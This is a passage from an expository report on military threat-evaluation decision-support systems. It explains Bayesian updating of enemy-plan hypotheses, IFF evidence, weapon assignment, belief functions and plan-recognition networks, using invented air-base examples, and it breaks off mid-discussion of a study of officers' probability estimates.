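# Military decision-support systems that rank defensive actions by what the enemy may be planning

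## What these systems do and the ideas they rest on

Military decision-support systems are computer programs that use information about a situation to rank or recommend actions. A person then chooses from these actions, or the system carries them out itself. Defensive systems use reports from radars, other sensors and intelligence staff to estimate the probability of each of several enemy plans, then rank the defender's possible responses.

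Suppose an air base's radar picks up a fast aircraft that nobody can identify. The base has three possible responses, and the software has to rank them while the aircraft approaches. The base can engage, which means firing an interceptor missile. It can take passive measures, such as dispersing its parked aircraft and setting out decoys. Or it can issue a warning and wait for more information. Firing could bring down an airliner, or a friendly jet with a broken radio, which would be friendly fire (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces). Waiting could leave the parked aircraft exposed to a bomber. Dispersal does less harm than either mistake, but it interrupts the base's work and will not stop a missile.

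### From report to action

Roux and van Vuuren (2007) note in their review of ground-based air defence, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, that the inner workings of such systems are usually secret. But they describe the general sequence, and the software at the air base would follow much the same steps.

Each radar first makes its own record of an aircraft. Track-management software then merges these records into a single track, which is the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed, heading and presumed identity. A badly chosen merging method can make the system perform worse than its worst single sensor. An operator called the air picture manager monitors the tracks and can correct them, for instance by changing the aircraft type or the label that marks a track as hostile.

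The next step, threat evaluation, estimates how dangerous each track is to what the defender is protecting. In the design that Roux and van Vuuren describe, typically only tracks labelled "hostile" or "unknown" reach this step, and the operator may treat all of them as threats. The air base example is more cautious because, until the ranking, it leaves open the possibility that the aircraft is harmless.

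A threat needs both capability and intent. Capability is fairly easy to judge from the type of aircraft, its weapons and its distance, but intent is much harder. The software can use speed, altitude and heading relative to the base, whether the aircraft has switched on a radar for aiming weapons, and whether it seems to be avoiding detection. But the relevant evidence may be scattered over hours and hundreds of kilometres and vary widely in kind, and nobody has a good causal model of how a particular pilot or commander thinks.

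One way to handle this is to list several hypotheses about what the enemy intends or plans and give each a probability. Not every aid does this. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) instead uses a method in which people compare criteria in pairs, derive weights from the comparisons and add up weighted scores. Such a score can put tracks in order of apparent danger, but it is not a probability, so it cannot be used to calculate expected loss. An action's expected loss is the sum of the losses it would bring under each hypothesis, each weighted by the probability of that hypothesis. The air base will rank its three responses by expected loss.

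If one of the responses is to shoot, the system must also decide which defensive weapon, if any, engages each threat, a step called weapon assignment. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes the task as allocating interceptors to incoming threats within geometric, time and operational limits. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Designers therefore often settle for a shortcut in which the system takes the threats one at a time, starting with the most dangerous, and gives each the best weapon still available.

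The shortcut can leave a threat uncovered even when the launchers could cover them all. Suppose two threats approach a base with two launchers. Launcher A can reach both threats, but launcher B can reach only the more dangerous one, and A is slightly better against that one. Software that goes threat by threat assigns A to the more dangerous threat and has nothing left that can reach the other. Software that considers both threats together covers both by assigning B to the more dangerous one and A to the other.

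The fire control operator now sees a list of threats in order of priority, with proposed responses. To accept a proposal to shoot, the operator sends an engagement order to the crew of a launcher or gun, perhaps after a warning order that let the crew start tracking the target. In an automatic mode, the system sends the engagement order itself. The crew reports whether it can comply, then whether it is tracking the target, has fired and has succeeded. The system receives these reports along with new radar reports, and the cycle starts again.

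### Ambiguous reports and Bayes' rule

Radar shows where an object is and how it moves, which reveals little about whose side it is on. Identification friend or foe (IFF) partly solves this problem by radio. An interrogator sends a coded question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. The newer American version, Mode 5, securely identifies friendly platforms within line of sight, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E. The platform must carry a working transponder. Despite its name, IFF can positively identify friends but not enemies, as Asia Times points out.

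A valid answer is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is ambiguous, because an enemy bomber, a civil aircraft without the military equipment and a friendly jet with a failed transponder would all fail to answer. This is why IFF is only one component of identification on systems such as Patriot and Aegis, the American land-based and ship-based air defences, as DOT&E notes.

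Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn ambiguous reports into revised probabilities. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after a report is proportional to its probability before the report, multiplied by the probability of getting that report if the hypothesis is true. For a hypothesis Hᵢ and a report E, the formula is:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)

Here P(Hᵢ) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the system takes the report into account, and P(Hᵢ | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E | Hᵢ) is the likelihood, the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true. The denominator sums over all the hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one. To use the rule, a designer needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each possible report under each hypothesis.

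An observation changes the relative probabilities of two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. If a bomber and an off-course airliner were equally likely to be silent on IFF, that silence would not help tell them apart, even if it alarmed the radar crew.

For the air base, three hypotheses will do:

| Enemy hypothesis | What it covers | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | An enemy aircraft on its way to strike the base | 0.10 |
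| Reconnaissance | An enemy aircraft that has come to observe | 0.20 |
| Not hostile | A friendly, neutral or civil aircraft | 0.70 |

The numbers are invented for illustration. A real base might get its priors from intelligence warnings and the usual traffic in that airspace, and two competent analysts could easily disagree about them. The hypotheses must not overlap. They must also cover every case, because the rule cannot raise the probability of a possibility that nobody listed.

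The ranking has to account for the size of the possible losses as well as the probabilities. On these priors, the aircraft is more likely than not to be harmless, and attack is the least probable of the three explanations. A system that acted only on the most probable explanation would therefore do nothing, even though a one-in-ten chance of attack may well justify moving aircraft that an attack would destroy.

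### Seconds and hours

The air base example belongs to one of two main families of system, the aids for air and missile defence, which must produce an answer within seconds. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic problem. Some threats are harder to destroy than others, and the defender has a fixed number of shots in each round and must commit them all before learning which worked.

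A warship's system often has only the ship itself to protect. Roux and van Vuuren report that such systems often run fully automatically when the main danger is a weapon launched from a distance. A ground-based system, by contrast, may have to protect several distant sites of unequal importance, with launchers that cannot reach all of them.

The other family helps the staffs of ground forces to plan, over minutes or hours. These systems work with courses of action, which are plans open to one side, described in enough detail to compare with others. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes one such aid, CADET, for US Army brigades. A planner enters a sketch and a short statement of the operation, typically 2 to 20 high-level tasks. CADET expands these in about 20 seconds into a schedule of up to 500 detailed actions. Including the user's work, a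 plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with 16 for a staff working by hand.

CADET uses rules to anticipate enemy actions. For example, when one friendly unit is to pass through the lines of another, the program searches for enemy artillery within range, assumes that it will fire on the passing troops, and adds a counteraction to the plan. It does not search through alternative enemy moves or reason about deception. The human planner still supplies the overall concept for the battle.

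How much a machine can take over depends on the decision. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, reporting on studies for the German Ministry of Defence, call a decision simple if knowing the facts settles it, and automatable if the facts would settle it but are not yet available, as with a contingency plan that takes effect only when a set event occurs. Complex decisions stay with the commander, though software can help. They concede that commanders most need help with unique decisions, while the available mathematical methods are best at routine ones. The choice at the air base looks automatable, since the base could decide in advance how to respond to a confirmed attacker. But the confirmation may not arrive in time, and the base then has to choose without it.

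### Who gives the order

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. If the software at the air base ranks "engage" first, no missile launches until the operator sends the order. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. In fully automatic operation, the system carries out the whole task without human intervention.

Roux and van Vuuren cite a five-step scale from the researcher Mica Endsley that runs from manual work to full automation. Two of the steps in between keep a human in the loop. In one, the computer offers options and the person chooses and acts. In the other, the computer recommends a single option and carries it out if the person consents. The second demands much less of the operator, but it may make automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, more likely.

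The US Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon system semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software in such a system may find targets, draw the operator's attention to them, prioritise those the operator has selected and time the shot, provided the operator still decides which targets to engage. An autonomous system can select and engage targets by itself once activated. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operator can step in and end an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

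The technology does not determine how much control the operator has. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator in the field still had to make the final decision to engage. South African doctrine likewise requires the operator of a ground-based air defence system to send each engagement order by hand.

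### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem about these systems holds only under the assumptions of its model. Chen and colleagues prove that spreading shots evenly over the surviving threats is optimal when all the threats are equally hard to destroy. Their model assumes that every incoming object is a threat and requires the defender to fire the full number of shots in every round. The defender cannot choose to warn and wait, so the theorem does not help an air base that has not yet identified what is approaching.

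Computer simulation can test a method on far more engagements than any military could stage, including cases too complicated for a mathematical proof. But the results depend on the programmer's assumptions, especially about how the enemy behaves.

Experiments with people include the users, whom the mathematics leaves out, but what they show depends on what the participants did. In a blind test of CADET, nine officers graded battle plans for five scenarios without knowing which came from the software and which from human staffs. The average grades were 4.2 for CADET and 4.4 for the humans, with a standard deviation of about 2, and Kott and Ownby conclude that the software saved time without loss of quality. With so few judges and such scattered grades, the test could have missed a real difference. The officers also judged the plans only as documents, since nobody carried them out.

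Combat tests these systems against a real enemy, with real consequences. One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen, but not to establish how often it happens, and it rarely reveals what the same crew would have done without the aid. Secrecy makes both the failure rate and the crew's likely unaided actions harder to find out.

Official documents are the best evidence of what a government permits and how it defines its terms, but they are weak evidence of what crews do in combat. They also go out of date. The American definitions above may change because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 directing the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

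## Theory: how sensor and intelligence reports become evidence

The arithmetic of Bayes' rule is simple, but the observation model that supplies the likelihoods is hard to build. The designer has to work out what observable signs each enemy plan would produce, and then how accurately the available sensors and informants would report them.

### Sensor errors and missing reports

Suppose the air base has a receiver that detects fire-control radar, which combat aircraft use to aim their weapons. At this distance, an attacker would have that radar on with probability 0.60, a reconnaissance aircraft with probability 0.10 and a harmless aircraft with probability 0.02. The receiver's detection rate, the probability that it picks up a radar that is on, is 0.90. Its false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports a radar when none is on, is 0.05. These numbers are invented, like the others in the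 air base example.

The likelihood of the report "fire-control radar on" under the attack hypothesis is the sum of the real detections and the false alarms:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56

The same calculation gives 0.135 for reconnaissance and 0.067 for not hostile. The report is therefore only about 8 times as probable for an attacker as for a harmless aircraft. With a perfect receiver it would be 30 times as probable, but nearly three quarters of this receiver's reports about harmless aircraft would be false alarms. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the receiver less sensitive, but it then misses more real radars.

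The absence of a report can also be evidence. If the receiver was working and pointing the right way, the probability of no report is 0.44 for an attacker and 0.933 for a harmless aircraft, so no report roughly halves the odds that the aircraft is an attacker rather than harmless. If the receiver was off, there would be no report under any hypothesis, so the odds stay the same. A database that records both cases as a blank does not distinguish a working receiver that detected nothing from one that was off.

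Other sensors measure quantities such as position and velocity, from which the software works out whether an aircraft is "heading for the base". *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report on threats to warships for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, uses the closest point of approach. This is the nearest the aircraft will come to the ship if both keep their present course and speed. The report predicts the time before a hit by adding the time to reach that point to the time to fly from there to the ship.

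Such measurements contain errors, which designers often describe with a normal distribution. If a hypothesis predicts the value μ and the sensor's error has standard deviation σ, the likelihood of measuring z is proportional to:

exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²)

Suppose an attacker would fly straight at the base, while airliners on a nearby civil route fly 10 degrees to one side of that line. The radar measures a heading 4 degrees off the line, on the same side. If the radar's heading error has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an airliner to produce this measurement. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees, an attacker is 12 times as likely to produce it. The software therefore needs to know the radar's typical error as well as its reading.

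For a planning staff, the observation may be a count of enemy units spread over a region. Olsson (2012) patented a method for detecting an attack before the enemy launches it, described in *Electronic system with methods for early detection and prediction*. Each hypothesis about the enemy's plan lists the type and quantity of resources the plan would need. The software converts sensor information into the same units, compares the results with the plan's requirements and updates each hypothesis's probability by Bayes' rule. The designer can set the requirements at the level that would give the enemy an even chance of success, or a 60 to 80% chance if the enemy wants a margin.

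Sensors sometimes detect less than the plan requires. Olsson lists several possible explanations: the enemy intends something smaller, has underestimated the task, or has forces that the defender's sensors missed. The last would be a reason to raise the alarm or send out more reconnaissance.

The detection rate can determine whether a low aircraft count points to a small raid or to a major attack that the sensors have only partly detected. Suppose a major attack would need 12 aircraft, a small raid would need 5, and the sensors have found 5. If they find each aircraft with probability 0.9, they would find all five aircraft in a small raid 59% of the time, but exactly five of the twelve in a major attack only about once in 21,000 times. The count then points overwhelmingly to the small raid. If they find each aircraft with probability 0.5, the probabilities are 3% and 19%, and the same count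 favours the major attack by about six to one. This assumes that the sensors find or miss each aircraft independently, which would be wrong if the enemy had hidden seven of the twelve in one hangar.

### How much to trust a human source

An informant has no measured detection rate, so intelligence officers use the Admiralty scale. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes the scale as two separate six-level ratings, one for the reliability of the source and one for the credibility of the message. The reliability grades run from A to F. According to *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), a B source has a history of giving valid information most of the time, and an E source has a history of giving invalid information. An F source has no record to judge, so the grade does not imply distrust.

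These grades are words, and Bayes' rule needs numbers. One simple conversion supposes that the source knows the truth and tells it with probability r. Otherwise the source reports an attack with some fixed probability g, whatever the enemy is planning. The likelihoods of the report "they will attack tonight" are then:

P(report | attack) = r + (1 − r) × g

P(report | no attack) = (1 − r) × g

With g at 0.3, a source with r = 0.8 makes the report about 14 times as probable if an attack is coming as if it is not. The ratio is 4.3 for r = 0.5 and 1.8 for r = 0.2. The model assumes that an unreliable source is nearly useless but never misleading. That assumption fails if the enemy controls the source, because the enemy might then use it to report that no attack is coming when one is.

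The designer chooses r for each grade by judgement, unless the staff has recorded how accurate the source's past reports were. Grade F is especially difficult because the source's reliability is unknown. If the designer treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally probable, a single report from an F source carries the same weight as one from a source known to have r = 0.5.

### Updating the air base's probabilities

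The air base now has one report that the unidentified aircraft has not answered the IFF interrogation and another that it is heading for the base. Each updated probability in the table is the prior multiplied by the two likelihoods, then divided by the sum of all such products, 0.2015.

| | Attack | Reconnaissance | Not hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood of no IFF reply | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
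| Likelihood of heading for the base | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.0855 | 0.0950 | 0.0210 |
| Posterior | 0.424 | 0.471 | 0.104 |

The probability that the aircraft is harmless has fallen from 0.70 to about 0.10. Most of this drop is due to the silence, which is more than nine times as probable from an enemy as from a harmless aircraft. Only the heading helps distinguish an attacker from a reconnaissance aircraft. It makes attack nearly as probable as reconnaissance, up from half as probable.

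The software can also process the reports one at a time. Using the silence alone, it gets probabilities of 0.268, 0.535 and 0.197. These become the priors for the heading report, and the final answer is the same. A system can therefore update whenever a report arrives, without reprocessing earlier ones.

Now suppose that the base's own IFF equipment is broken and cannot receive a reply from any aircraft. Silence then has a likelihood of 0.95 under all three hypotheses, so it cancels out and only the heading affects the result. The posteriors become 0.225 for attack, 0.25 for reconnaissance and 0.525 for not hostile, so the assessment changes from probably hostile to probably not hostile even though the aircraft's behaviour is the same.

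The observation model must therefore include the health of the sensor. If the base is unsure whether its equipment works, it can average the two cases. With a probability b that the equipment is broken, the likelihood of silence from a harmless aircraft is:

0.10 × (1 − b) + 0.95 × b

If b is 0.05, the posterior for not hostile is 0.142. If b is 0.5, it is 0.379.

The base can estimate b by interrogating known friendly aircraft. Suppose the equipment has a 2% chance of being broken, and that even working equipment gets no reply from one friendly aircraft in ten. If one friendly aircraft fails to reply, the probability of a fault rises to 16%. A second failure raises it to 65% and a third to 95%. A system that monitors known friendly aircraft can thus detect the fault before it misidentifies an unknown one. IFF equipment has failed in operation, for example on the American cruiser USS Gettysburg.

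### Reports that share a cause

Multiplying the two likelihoods in the table was legitimate only if, under each hypothesis, the silence and the heading were independent. The general rule for two reports is:

P(E₁, E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H)

The last term is the probability of the second report given both the hypothesis and the first report. If the second report is a copy of the first, this probability is 1 under every hypothesis, so the copy should not change how likely each hypothesis is.

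Suppose the base's radar sends its heading report to headquarters, and headquarters sends it back in an intelligence summary. Software that treats the summary as a new observation multiplies by the likelihoods 0.90, 0.50 and 0.30 again. The posteriors become 0.589 for attack, 0.363 for reconnaissance and 0.048 for not hostile. Attack is now the most probable explanation, although the summary contained no new evidence. Another copy of the report would raise the probability of attack to 0.73.

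Repeated measurements can cause the same error without any copying. If the software treats each silence as independent evidence, a second silence lowers the probability that the aircraft is harmless from 0.104 to 0.012, and a third lowers it to about 0.001. But a friendly jet whose transponder has failed will stay silent every time, so each further interrogation wrongly raises the software's estimate of the probability that it is an enemy.

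The remedy is to put the shared cause into the model. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and the direct influences between them. Designers need to specify each variable's probabilities only for each combination of values of the variables that directly influence it, and multiplying the relevant probabilities gives the probability of the whole situation. Designers can use such networks to model whole enemy plans, but here they need to add only one variable, whether the aircraft has a working transponder. If one harmless aircraft in ten lacks a working transponder and all the others always reply, the probability that a harmless aircraft stays silent is 0.10 whether it is interrogated once or a hundred times.

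It is harder to tell whether human reports are independent. Two agents may have heard the same rumour from the same officer. An analyst may also raise a message's credibility grade because it agrees with the radar, and the software then counts the radar evidence twice, once directly and once through the grade. The software can correct for such overlaps only if each report carries a record of where its information came from. Without that record, a cautious designer can have the software treat a cluster of similar reports as one.

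### Belief functions

As grade F showed, a single number for r in ordinary probability cannot distinguish a source the staff knows is right half the time from one it knows nothing about. The main alternative is the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. It distributes a total weight of 1, called the "mass", over single hypotheses and sets of hypotheses. Evidence that an aircraft is an enemy of unknown purpose puts mass on the set {attack, reconnaissance} without dividing it between the two. Complete ignorance puts all the mass on the set of all three hypotheses.

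Each hypothesis then has a belief, which is the mass that specifically supports it, and a plausibility, which is all the mass that does not contradict it. Under complete ignorance, the hypothesis of an attack has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

Dempster's rule combines two mass assignments, m₁ and m₂. It multiplies the mass on each set B in one by the mass on each set C in the other, and gives the product to the hypotheses that the two sets share:

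m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all B and C whose overlap is A, divided by (1 − K)

K is the sum of the products for pairs with no overlap, which represent contradictions. The rule discards these products and rescales the rest. It assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so it still counts a copy of a report as new evidence. If a report has a mass of 0.3 on "hostile" and 0.7 on ignorance, combining it with a copy of itself raises the mass on "hostile" to 0.51.

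*An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, by Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, applies the theory to air combat. An evidential network resembles a Bayesian network but uses mass in place of probabilities. The paper's network has 13 variables and rates the threat from 0 to 10 by adding scores for hostile intent and capability. The intent score rises by one point each for evasive manoeuvres, countermeasures such as jamming, a state of war and a non-friendly aircraft, and by two points for an active fire-control radar. The capability score combines weapon range with how imminent an attack is.

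The network can express expert knowledge as a range. One of its rules gives a confidence of between 10 and 30% that an aircraft is non-friendly if it does not answer IFF. When an aircraft does not answer, the rule assigns a mass of 0.10 to non-friendly, 0.70 to friendly and 0.20 to "either". The range could show an operator that the experts are unsure of their own rule, which a single probability of 0.20 would not show.

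But this rule gives a posterior probability, how often silent aircraft turn out to be non-friendly. That depends on which other aircraft are flying, so experts who learned the rule in peacetime would need a new one in war. A likelihood, the probability that a friendly aircraft is silent, would change much less.

The mix-up matters when the network combines rules. The network has another rule, with the same percentages, for aircraft that do not follow a flight plan. If an aircraft neither answers IFF nor follows a flight plan, Dempster's rule raises the belief that it is friendly from 0.70 to about 0.90. The second suspicious sign makes the aircraft look safer because each rule includes the assumption that most aircraft are friendly, and combining the rules counts that assumption twice.

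The published results do not fit this rule either. Hammond reran the network for a case in which every sign points to danger and got a probability of 0.40 for the top threat level. The rules as written give about 0.05. Leaving out the 30% upper limit, so that silence can never count in favour of friendliness, gives 0.40. Hammond had not rigorously tested the software and urged caution about its results.

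Belief functions also lose much of their advantage when they are used to make a decision. Benavoli and colleagues hold that belief functions cannot guide one directly, so the network first converts mass into probabilities. This step, called the pignistic transformation, divides the mass on each set equally among its members. With no information, each of the 11 threat levels gets a probability of 0.0909, the same as if the experts had good evidence that all 11 were equally likely.

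The probability also depends on how the designer divides the possibilities. Under complete ignorance at the air base, attack, reconnaissance and not hostile would each get one third, so the aircraft would be hostile with probability two thirds. If the designer merged attack and reconnaissance into a single hypothesis, "hostile", that probability would drop to one half.

Ordinary probability can also show ignorance by repeating the calculation over a range of assumptions. As the assumed probability that a harmless aircraft stays silent rises from 0.10 to 0.95, the posterior probability that the aircraft is not hostile rises from 0.104 to 0.525. The uncertainty matters to the decision only if the best response changes within that range, in which case the operator knows to check the assumption about silence.

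### What the extra detail costs

The 13 variables in the air combat network can take 2,661,120 combinations of values. A belief function can assign mass to any set of these combinations, and there are 2 to the power of 2,661,120 such sets. When Benavoli and colleagues tried to combine everything at once, their computer had not finished after 48 hours.

They avoided this by combining a few variables at a time and dropping each variable once nothing else depended on it. This method gives exactly the same answer as the full calculation and took 3 to 5 seconds, depending on the order in which variables were dropped. They arranged the steps in a tree, so that a new report requires recalculation only along its own branch. The saving is greatest when each variable interacts with only a few others.

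Hammond adapted the method to naval threats in a prototype with 16 variables. Setting up the model was a bigger obstacle than computing time. The input for one example took more than 1,000 lines of code, and the inherited software had no manual. Hammond still judged evidential networks more likely than Bayesian ones to give realistic priorities, because they can represent ignorance. That judgement rests on the theory, since the prototype had no validated results. Hammond also called evidential networks significantly more complex mathematically.

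Both networks give probabilities for a threat level, which is a sum of points rather than an enemy plan, so they are no more useful than weighted scores for calculating expected loss. The naval model also mixes danger with the risks of firing, so it gives a threat near friendly ships lower priority than an otherwise equal one, even though both may be just as likely to attack.

### What the Pentagon asked for in September 2026

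The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has requested software that combines reports on a much larger scale to track and identify space and missile threats. Responses to the solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, are due by 24 September 2026. The inputs include live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geographical data and classified intelligence reports. According to the solicitation, existing tools have difficulty distinguishing objects that are close together and keeping their threat models current.

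The software must display new data, or make it available to queries, within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. It must handle about 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. Its alerts must include confidence scores and support workflows with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or no human at all. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) links the growing interest in such tools to the shortage of interceptors, which forces operators to decide quickly where to use them.

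DIU also requires transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. Such a record would let the software recognise when an intelligence summary repeats a radar report it already has, provided that the record stays with the report each time it is restated.

The solicitation does not define "confidence". The score could be a posterior probability, a degree of belief or a number from a machine-learning model that corresponds to neither. The difference matters most in an automated workflow, where a score above some threshold might trigger a response. One test is whether the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of alerts scored 0.8 turn out to be right. DIU favours vendors who can show improvements in accuracy and validate their models against representative test cases. It gives exact figures for speed but sets no maximum false-alarm rate or minimum accuracy.

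## Theory: how the enemy's possible plans are represented

The air base's three hypotheses are about a single aircraft. A plan for a whole enemy division or air force has many more parts, and the designer must decide how many to model. The simplest systems hold a short list of plans and score each one. More elaborate ones also model why the enemy would choose a plan and what its units would do to carry it out.

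### A scored list

*Combining Decision Analysis and Artificial Intelligence Techniques* (Lehner, McIntyre and colleagues, 1985) describes AI/ENCOA, a prototype built for the US Army to help intelligence analysts judge what the force facing a division would do. The program compared four enemy courses of action: a primary attack, a secondary attack, defence and withdrawal. If an attack looked likely, a second model compared the routes it might take.

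The analyst answered questions about terrain, weather and the two forces. Rules turned each answer into a score for every option, and the program added the scores up:

S(option) = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ(option)

Here sᵢ is the option's score on factor i and wᵢ is the weight of that factor. In the published example, troops can see and shoot to a distance of between 1,500 and 3,000 metres. This answer gives 80 points to a primary attack, 90 each to a secondary attack and defence, and 50 to withdrawal. The factor has 17% of the weight within terrain, and terrain has 15% of the total, so the factor's overall weight is about 2.6%. After all eight terrain questions, the scores are 37 for a primary attack, 58 for a secondary attack, 63 for defence and 26 for withdrawal.

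These scores estimate how well each option would suit the enemy, using weights that fit the outlook of a Soviet commander in Europe. Like other weighted scores, they are not probabilities, even if each is divided by their total of 184. To turn them into probabilities, the designer would need to know how reliably such a commander picks the most suitable option, since one who values surprise might avoid it.

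Adding up scores also lets a strength in one factor make up for a fatal weakness in another. For example, an enemy without bridging equipment, which is one of the program's factors, cannot take tanks across a deep river, however good the terrain is on the other side.

An earlier version required analysts to set the scores and weights themselves, and an informal evaluation at Fort Bragg suggested that they might resist learning how. In AI/ENCOA, analysts instead answered factual questions, such as how many enemy divisions were within 15 km of the front, and could answer "don't know".

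### A network of intent, capability and behaviour

A Bayesian network uses probabilities throughout, and it can keep what the enemy wants separate from what the enemy can do. In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) reviewed the parameters that earlier work had suggested for judging air threats and used their findings to build a network that can handle imperfect observations. They tested it on a synthetic scenario, which can show whether the estimates respond sensibly to events, but not how often real aircraft with the same readings turn out to be attackers.

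The staff could use a small network to judge whether the enemy plans to bomb the air base tonight. The enemy's intent and capability influence the plan, the plan influences whether refuelling aircraft move forward, and their movement influences what a satellite analyst reports. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Variable | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Intent: the enemy command wants to bomb the base | 0.30 |
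| Capability: its bombers are ready and in range | 0.50 |
| Plan: a raid tonight | 0.80 with intent and capability; 0.10 with intent alone, using other aircraft; 0 without intent |
| Movement: refuelling aircraft move forward | 0.70 if there is a raid; 0.10 if not |
| Report: the analyst reports the movement | 0.90 if it happened; 0.02 if not |

Before any report, the probability of a raid is:

0.30 × (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.135

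Now the analyst reports that refuelling aircraft have moved forward. The likelihood of this report is 0.636 if the enemy plans a raid and 0.108 if not, counting both real movements and mistaken reports. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a raid to 0.48. The report also changes the probabilities of intent and capability, because both make a raid more likely. Then a reliable source reveals that all the bombers are under repair.

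| | Intent | Capability | Raid tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.135 |
| After the report of refuelling aircraft | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| After the news that the bombers are under repair | 0.39 | 0 | 0.15 |

The news about the bombers lowers the probability of intent from 0.58 to 0.39, since the refuelling aircraft now probably moved for some other reason. If the news had come before the report, it would not have changed the probability of intent, because the network treats intent and capability as independent. A single threat score would hide the difference between tonight's danger, which has nearly returned to its original level, and the probability of intent, which is still higher than it was at the start. That higher probability gives the staff reason to find out when the repairs will finish.

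The network describes five yes-or-no variables with ten probabilities, whereas listing every combination would take 31. This advantage disappears if one variable depends directly on too many others. A plan that depended on ten yes-or-no factors would need 1,024 probabilities for that variable alone.

### Reusable fragments

A network drawn for one base on one night is of little use when the number of tanks, aircraft and headquarters is unknown. To address this problem, Robert Suzić of the Swedish Defence Research Agency proposed assembling networks from reusable fragments as the situation requires, in *A generic model of tactical plan recognition for threat assessment* (2005). Plan recognition means inferring an opponent's plan from their actions.

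A fragment is a template for one part of the situation. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (Park and Laskey, 2018) gives a simple example in which one fragment relates a target's speed to its speed a moment earlier, and the threat to a protected site depends on that speed. For one target observed at three moments, the software fills in the templates and joins them into an ordinary Bayesian network. If more targets appear, it makes more copies of the templates.

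Suzić's framework has four main kinds of variable. Utility, which is what the enemy stands to gain or lose, influences the plan. The plan influences the state of the enemy's units, such as their position and movement, and the state influences the observations. This separation makes a model easier to maintain. If the defender buys a better radar, the designer only has to change the link between state and observation. If the enemy's war aims change, the designer can revise the utilities and keep the rest. But Park and Laskey point out that the framework does not specify which fragments and variables a new application needs, so they published a standard set.

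The estimates can also be used to direct the sensors they rely on. In *Particle filter-based information acquisition for robust plan recognition*, Johansson and Suzić simulated two defended positions facing nine hostile platoons, grouped into three companies. The defenders had fast but imprecise drones and slow but more accurate hidden ground observers. The software estimated plans for both platoons and companies, because a platoon's movement can look harmless until the other platoons' movements show that it is part of an attack. It then prioritized observing the platoons that seemed most threatening or whose positions were most uncertain.

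When no sensor is watching a platoon, the software keeps many guesses about its position and moves each one across the map. If the road forks, some guesses can follow one branch and the rest the other. A single average position might put the platoon in a field between the two roads, where it would not be.

At each step, the software picks one of the defended positions for each guess and steers the guess towards it, so the guesses get closer to the defenders the longer a platoon goes unseen. If the plan model treats an approach as a sign of attack, the estimated probability of attack can rise without new evidence. Johansson and Suzić acknowledge that the steering builds in a general assumption about the enemy's intentions. A designer could reduce the problem by making some of the guesses halt or withdraw.

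### Asking people for the numbers

Brown, Santos and Bell, in *Knowledge Acquisition for Adversary Course of Action Prediction Models*, consider experts on the particular enemy the most important source for the model's probability tables. Written doctrine provides a foundation, but planners also need past cases and current political information. In their method, planners list the enemy's possible objectives, the actions that would serve each objective, and the signs that could reveal each action.

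Their confidence rested partly on earlier software that inferred what cooperative people were trying to do, for example from computer users' keystrokes and mouse movements. Unlike those users, an enemy commander has reason to mislead the software.

An expert's probability estimates may also contradict one another. Carr (2008), in *Investigating the applicability of Bayesian networks to the analysis of military intelligence*, asked 13 British Army officers, all majors or above, to imagine advancing on an enemy outpost that had a 50% chance of being reinforced. The officers first estimated the probabilities needed for a Bayesian network, such as how often a reconnaissance team would report armour if armour was present. They then directly estimated the probability of reinforcement after various reports, without knowing that their earlier answers already implied values for it.

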